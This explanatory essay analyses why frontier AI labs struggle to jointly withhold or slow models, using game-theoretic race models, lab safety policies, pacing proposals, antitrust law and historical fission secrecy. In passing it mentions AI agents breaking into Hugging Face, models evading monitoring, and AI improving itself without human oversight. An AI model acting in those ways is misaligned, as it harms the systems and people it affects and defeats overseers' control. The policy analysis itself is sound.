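Two lab heads have described their position in terms that fit the second table. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which models why coordination is hard.

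On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, writing that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

Refusing the dare would prove less than Sacks suggested, because in the second game a sincere lab also refuses if it doubts its rivals. Cheng (2026) lists three steps in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, and a lab could take only one of them alone, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two were common limits among companies in democracies and an understanding with authoritarian governments.

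### Many developers

Restraint is much harder to keep up when there are more developers. If each of *n* developers independently holds back with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them do is 0.9 to the power *n*.

| Developers able to release | Chance that all hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

If ten developers decided independently, each would have to be about 99% likely to hold back for there to be a 90% chance that all of them did. Their decisions are probably not independent, since they watch one another and deal with some of the same governments. If all ten always decided alike, each would need to be only 90% likely to hold back. But the number of developers is rising, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that since 2023 the number of companies making open-weight models has grown faster than the number making closed ones.

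The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in 1983 with an imaginary island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, so no landowner gains by building higher than that. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Withholding a dangerous AI capability is similar. Once one developer releases it to everyone, the others prevent little harm by holding back and still pay the full commercial cost.

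Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 after its launch, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so restraint has to hold every time a developer faces the choice. If each decision independently carries a 10% chance of release, ten developers that each decide twice have the same 12% chance of all holding back as twenty that each decide once.

Some developers also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes openness as a competitive choice that can cut a developer's costs or win price-sensitive customers. If the leading labs withhold their best models, a follower's open model may become the strongest available, which makes publishing more attractive to the follower.

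### The most optimistic lab decides

Labs that cared only about the public good could still release too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates its value to the world, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore be taken if even one person mistakenly estimates its value as positive.

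Let the action's true value be *V*, which is negative, and let *F* be the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one of *N* people acts is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

A release that does more harm than good can happen if even one lab misjudges its value. If the labs' errors are independent and normally distributed, and the true value of release is one standard deviation below zero, a single lab makes this mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one lab makes it is about 50% with four labs and 82% with ten. If expected profit leads each of four labs to overrate a release by half a standard deviation, the chance rises from 50% to 77%.

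One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a few imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could undo the release.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position set a higher bar for acting. In one of their examples, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but the bar rises to 0.54 standard deviations when two people could act and to 1 when four could. The rule works only if everyone knows roughly how many others could act and everyone follows it. If only one lab raises its bar, the decision falls to the next most optimistic lab.

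The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without general consent often do good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their proposed rule. The record in AI is also unclear. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse after the GPT-2 replica appeared, while Stable Diffusion did both harm and good.

The calculation also assumes that the labs' errors are independent. But the labs run many of the same tests, so they may make the same errors. If their errors were identical, adding labs would not raise the chance of a mistake.

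### Formal models of AI races

Most models of AI races cover how fast labs develop AI, but not whether a lab should sell a model it has already finished. The two decisions are connected because sales pay for the next model, but a result about one may not hold for the other.

#### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus the precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability that depends on how many precautions it skipped. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is

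1 − *μ*/(*en*)

where *n* is the number of teams, *μ* is how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions, and *e* is how much each team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). When the formula gives a negative number, the teams take full precautions. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving *e* removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

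In this example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The model's main assumption is that one team wins everything. Several labs now sell similar AI models at once, so a lab that comes second still earns a lot.

#### Shared disasters and trust

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each step raises a firm's profit but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If another month would raise profit by 5% and carry a 3% risk, the firm continues whatever its rival does, as in the first table. With a 6% risk, it wants to stop if its rival will stop too, as in the second.

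Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms stop once the risk is that high, if each sees immediately when the other has stopped. If firms are slow to learn this, or if each strongly suspects that its rival would not stop under any circumstances, there are also outcomes in which neither ever stops. The result depends on firms being unable to start again after stopping.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption and let two firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. Suppose that, at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 10%, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is, there are three cases:

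| Yearly risk of disaster | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Racing |
| About 5% to 10% | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above about 10% | Keeping pace with safety, but not permanent racing |

In the middle case, both firms prefer to keep pace, but a firm that slows down alone only loses its lead. In the last case, a firm benefits from slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

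Secrecy makes this kind of cooperation harder. If a firm can hide a new model for six months, it can race for that long before its rival responds. If developing safely halves a firm's speed, racing for those six months gains it the equivalent of three months of full-speed development. A lab that keeps its best models for internal use may therefore reduce the risk of misuse but make it harder for rivals to trust any agreement to slow down. This theoretical model assumes two identical firms that suffer equally from a disaster.

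#### One lab slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab achieves by slowing down alone. In the paper's model, three labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research while AI advances from automating AI engineering to outperforming top human experts. Reaching that level sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab ruins all three.

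In this model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the total hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, by at least 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 points, enough to make up for getting their money a month later. The threshold is higher in a race because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, which adds 0.5 points, and fears losing the prize, which adds the other 7.5.

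The table shows the chance of disaster when one lab limits its research and when all three accept the same limit. Without any limit, each lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

| Limit on research, as a share of compute | Rivals' research if one lab accepts it | Chance of disaster if one lab accepts it | Chance of disaster if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
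| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One lab's restraint reduces risk by only 27% to 30% as much as a common rule would. That is still a large benefit if the risk is close to 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats that figure as the upper end of a range and also tries 25%, at which a racing lab would accept a month's delay for a 1.7-point cut in risk. Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers, so it cannot be used to estimate what a lab loses by keeping a finished AI model off sale.

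#### Openness during the race

In Gan's model, openness slows labs down, the opposite of its effect on a lab that fears misuse. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and Gan notes that their releases also reach foreign rivals.

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel also treat openness as part of the race, according to Commey, with labs choosing how open to be while still developing their models. Commey instead models what happens once the AI model exists. The difference matters for policy because a lab that expects to publish may invest less in getting ahead, whereas a lab with a finished model has already spent the money.

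### Is restraint more durable than the games suggest?

#### Leaders and followers

A lab that is far ahead can wait longer without being overtaken. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30% of full precautions if *e* is 1 and 60% if *e* is 0.5. Amodei made the same argument about countries, writing that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

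The leading labs overtake one another every few weeks or months, so none has enough of a lead to wait long. A lab that is behind has even less reason to hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players of a simplified game to develop AI less safely, though companies may not behave the same way.

#### Rivals that copy restraint

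Rivals sometimes follow one lab's restraint, as Connor Leahy did with his GPT-2 replica and OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber, though in both cases someone else soon released a comparable system. Advocates of a pause by one lab argue that restricting Mythos alarmed governments more than the model's abilities alone would have, and that a three-month pause would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google to join. They may be right, but nobody has tried such a pause, and a lab could not easily repeat it if it failed.

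The September endorsements are weaker evidence than a delayed product, because executives give up little by agreeing in public. Moonshot, which was not part of that exchange, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than eight weeks later.

#### Retaliation

Labs release many models, so they can punish a rival that breaks ranks. Suppose that two labs in the first table withhold every model until one of them releases, and then both release every model from then on. A lab that always withholds gets 3 each round. One that breaks ranks gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. If a lab values the next round at a fraction *d* of the current one, withholding pays when

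3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

which requires *d* to be at least one third. That is easy to satisfy when rounds are a few months apart. If a lab could cheat for four rounds before its rival noticed, *d* would have to be at least 0.76. Rivals notice a public release on the same day, so labs can police restraint on sales more easily than restraint on secret research.

The threat that rivals will respond with their own releases deters a lab less when it thinks the next model could decide the race, because it then cares little about what happens afterward. The threat also does little to deter a developer that gives its models away and has few sales to lose. If ten labs are holding back, a release by any one of them could lead all the others to release theirs too.

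#### Reputation

Withholding a model can win a lab customers, staff or goodwill from governments. In the first table, withholding would be the better choice in every case if it brought a reputational reward worth more than 1 whatever the rival did. If Amodei is right that withholding Mythos Preview hurt Anthropic commercially, the reward in that case was smaller than the loss.

#### "Others will do it anyway"

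In the stag hunt, the belief that the other lab will probably release can be self-fulfilling. If both labs hold it, both release, and each takes the result as proof that it was right.

Bostrom and colleagues describe how, in 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

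Anthropic has used a version of this argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic did not pause alone because it would fall behind its competitors and would not achieve its safety aims. OpenAI's position in June was that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

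The belief that rivals will release anyway is self-fulfilling only if those rivals would otherwise have held back, and in most known cases they would not have. OpenAI had probably finished GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Stability AI, Moonshot and Zhipu routinely publish their models' weights. The belief is more likely to be self-fulfilling among the leading closed labs, whose chief executives say they would slow down together.

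Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited their most capable hacking tools to vetted customers since the spring of 2026. Neither has lifted this restriction, so two closed labs can sustain this kind of restraint for months, at least while they sell filtered versions to everyone else. But since August, people who could not pass either company's vetting have been able to download GLM-5.3 instead.

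## Conditional promises, agreements and laws

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written down how a competitor's behaviour could change their safety rules. This makes those rules conditional commitments, which are promises to hold back that lapse or loosen if competitors do not hold back too. In principle, such a commitment lets a lab promise restraint without the risk of being the only one to withhold a model. Whether it makes joint restraint more likely depends on its wording.

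### What the labs have promised

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training or delay release if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. By October 2024 the policy contained an exception. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

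Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, and dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

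Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. Both depend on its rivals and concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
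| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

METR's October estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate is close to the "highly capable" threshold, though it uses a different baseline. If Anthropic crossed that threshold today, it would probably not have to delay. OpenAI and Google also have strong research models, so Anthropic could hardly show that it was alone. It would also struggle to show that every competitor had contained the risk, especially if those included Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an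 appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Version 3.0 does make it harder for executives to excuse a release quietly. If Anthropic justifies a release largely on the grounds that other developers pose the same risk anyway, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and independent trust must also approve the decision.

Under its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a high-risk model there without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

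The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer and included no test like OpenAI's for deciding when rivals had fallen short. Google DeepMind wrote that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

### The case against the clauses, and the defence

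Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reported a "rather negative" initial reaction but noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, maintains that the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious public goals work better.

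Critics also object that clauses like these let every lab wait for the others. Suppose ten labs have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and one releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 30. Under a rule like OpenAI's, each of the other nine could drop to 31 and still truthfully say it was more careful than the first lab. The rule about overall risk might not stop them, since the risk each lab added could look small.

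The conditions for loosening are also easier to meet than those for tightening. Everyone can see a careless release, and one is enough for OpenAI to reconsider its safeguards. Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals applies only if it has strong evidence about all of them, and labs reveal little about their unreleased models. In the game where each lab prefers to withhold if its rival does, a promise to match restraint would help both labs settle on withholding much more than a promise that mainly explains when a lab may stop being careful.

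The defence of conditional promises is that a lone pause would give the lead to less careful developers. It is strongest when rivals are close behind and plan to release anyway, as OpenAI probably did when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is weaker for a lab with a long lead, so Anthropic retained its promise to delay in that case. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the promise is nearly empty because Anthropic's lead is likely to be less than a month.

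A clause that permits a lab to loosen its safeguards doesn't require it to. The weak safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 gave OpenAI a plausible reason to use its clause in August, but OpenAI still vets the customers for its most capable hacking tools. Although OpenAI's clause lets its safety depend on what rivals do, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said no company should allow this.

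### The 2026 proposals for joint restraint

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable pause in frontier development. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* listed three requirements for such a pause, none of which existed: a way for labs to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreed thresholds for when progress was too fast, and a body with the authority to call a halt.

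#### Amodei's plan

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more limited proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the rate at which models improve so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of models could behave.

Anthropic committed itself to only the first of his three steps, which is to admit outside evaluators, and has since begun working with some. Under the plan, the evaluators get continuing access like an employee's so that they can check a company's safety practices, training methods and compliance with any limits. The other two steps require agreement from other parties. One is to set limits on the rate of unchecked progress across companies in democratic countries, and the other is to reach an understanding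 with authoritarian governments.

A month later, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus likewise made slowing down depend on the whole industry.

Amodei went somewhat further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human oversight, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

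He also estimated the delay to pretraining (the first stage of training) of Anthropic's next model at six weeks or more. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he considers six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By the straight-line formula in the section on lost revenue, a six-week delay would cost about 41% of the premium from a six-month lead and 71% from a three-month lead, if rivals kept working throughout. Anthropic therefore sometimes slows down alone, though for weeks at a time.

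Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. If it trained four such models a year, it would keep its newest model out of that research for 56 days, or 15% of the year. Its researchers could still use the previous model during each wait.

#### Pachocki's limit

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that labs could measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by how well they predict text after pretraining. A model reads text that it did not see in training and gives a probability *p* to each word fragment that actually comes next. Its loss over *n* fragments, and its perplexity, are

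loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. A model with a loss of 0.99 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.7 equally likely text fragments, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 fragments.

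Under the proposal, labs would promise not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki gave neither a level for the first limit nor a date. Labs would agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims, but OpenAI named no outside verifier.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss figures and three objections to relying on loss. The first is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is weaker, scoring 137 against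 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the wrong model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model stayed as strong. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He would also track how capable the finished model is, how well it evades monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

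OpenAI's data support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The proposal may still work better over the next few years than it would have over the last few, because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

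| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | All frontier development, for a time | Nobody yet |
| Amodei, September | The rate of unchecked progress | Outside evaluators inside each company |
| Amodei, November | The same, by law, with risk assessments and a limit on AI improving itself | Auditors and embedded evaluators |
| Pachocki, November | Pretraining beyond an agreed loss, along with other measurements | The labs, checking one another |

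These proposals mostly concern building models, whereas withholding concerns a model that already exists. An agreement to build more slowly could still reduce the commercial cost of withholding, because a lab that delayed a release would fall less far behind its competitors. The agreement would not restrict models that labs had already finished.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and observes that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A common limit could make it harder for rivals to overtake the leader. But OpenAI, which had lost ground to Anthropic, also backed the idea. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September at "a real competitive cost".

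### How physicists kept fission results secret

After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, physicists faced a problem similar to the AI labs'. If a splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and suggested that they keep any such finding private. The historian Spencer Weart later used the participants' letters and telegrams to reconstruct what happened next.

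Joliot-Curie's group found the neutrons and published in *Nature* on 18 March. At the end of March, Szilard's friends cabled Paris asking the group to hold back its next results, and British physicists were ready to help. The French refused. They had heard that an American press service had already reported related work, and they expected someone else to publish if they did not. Szilard and his colleagues then published too. On 22 April the French reported that each split atom released about 3.5 neutrons. The figure was too high, but it suggested that a chain reaction would work. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

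The second attempt began in 1940, after the war had started. In June two American physicists announced the discovery of neptunium, the first element heavier than uranium, and the British protested at the publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask for publication to be delayed. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors whose papers were delayed kept their claim to have been first. The paper announcing plutonium arrived in January 1941 and was published in 1946.

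Secrecy seems to have misled the Germans. Enrico Fermi's group in New York had found that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German scientists tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made. Secrecy also alerted the Soviets. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

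In 1939 one group of physicists in Paris could undo everyone else's restraint by publishing. In 1940 France was under German occupation, most of the remaining leading physicists outside Germany were on the same side, and the journals were a common checkpoint for their papers. AI has no such checkpoint, because labs sell access from their own servers and developers can publish weights on many websites. Physicists also got the credit they had postponed, whereas a lab cannot later recover sales it lost while a rival had the better model.

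### Competition law

Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement to cut output without considering its motives. Labs that jointly promised not to sell their best models would take a large legal risk. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

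Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is dangerous. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) concluded that antitrust law might prevent a pause of the kind Anthropic proposed in June. Amodei also concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

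The law allows a lab to decide on its own to withhold a model after reading a rival's published policy, as long as the two have not agreed to do so. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could adopt individually, which is legally safer than signing a contract. Labs may also lobby together for a law that binds them all. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements that legally protect the companies taking part, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

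European law has been more flexible at least once. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because the reductions in energy use and pollution outweighed the loss of choice. Labs could make a similar case for withholding a dangerous model, but they would have to show a large public benefit that a looser agreement would not have achieved.

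### Verification

Labs can see one another's releases, but an agreement to limit training concerns what happens inside each company.

If such an agreement used perplexity, it would have to specify in detail how to measure it. Models split text into fragments in different ways, which changes the score. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 90 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 100 fragments and the other into 80 larger ones, their average losses are 0.90 and about 1.13, so the second looks much further from the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. But the labs also measure on different private code, and a shared test would lose its value as soon as someone trained on it.

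Embedded evaluators could keep a shared test confidential, run it inside each lab and look for signs of manipulation. They would need access to every training run, and the labs would have to trust them with secrets worth billions of dollars. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the labs, encourages companies to admit such evaluators, according to Amodei. Altman says the labs agreed under the accord to establish safety standards.

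### Developers outside the jurisdiction

Even a perfectly enforced American agreement would not bind Moonshot or Zhipu, whose open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about three to seven months. If all American labs withheld a model for longer than that, users could switch to a Chinese one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability is developed within a jurisdiction. The paper suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's larger plan is international. That order makes sense while the American lead lasts. Amodei would try to lengthen that lead by tightening controls on the chips China can buy, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the three bills Amodei backs.

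In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and some of the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and does not cover access through websites and programming interfaces. Later open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The rules would therefore do little at first to keep Chinese models from foreign users, but a licensing requirement could let Beijing block a particular release.

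The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. President Trump said at his November meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Neither government has announced a commitment about releasing or withholding models.

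### What the laws require before a release

American state laws make labs disclose their precautions but mostly let them decide whether to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

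California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking a safety framework that the developer itself published. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives labs a reason to promise less and to include exceptions that depend on what competitors do. The fine is small for a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger power, which is to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. The Commission could block an American or Chinese company's sales there, but it could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

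A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the draft was not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording, and Amodei's November essay says that states should be free to go further than any federal law in most areas. In June, the government had made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 without such a law.

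A court test like the one in the draft would help most when a lab was about to release something plainly catastrophic, but would do little against a series of releases that each added a small risk. A rule that applied the same waiting period to every large developer would better address competition between the American labs, because none could win customers by releasing first. The waiting period would still have to be short enough that foreign open-weight models did not make it pointless.

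### Shared restraint on cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made a joint statement about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and passwords. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause such research, but they announced no pause. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

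This kind of restraint costs much less than withholding a model. The companies kept back some results but went on selling their products, so neither gave the other a chance to take its customers. Only a few people were asked to cooperate, and the government wanted them to. The arrangement resembles the fission embargo of 1940 more than it resembles an agreement to stop selling models.

It also has the same weakness as the 1939 attempt, because one outsider could undo it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Neither Google nor the Chinese developers were party to the statement. If one of them finds the same weaknesses, the restriction will have helped only to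 the extent that the companies used the time to get vulnerable systems replaced.
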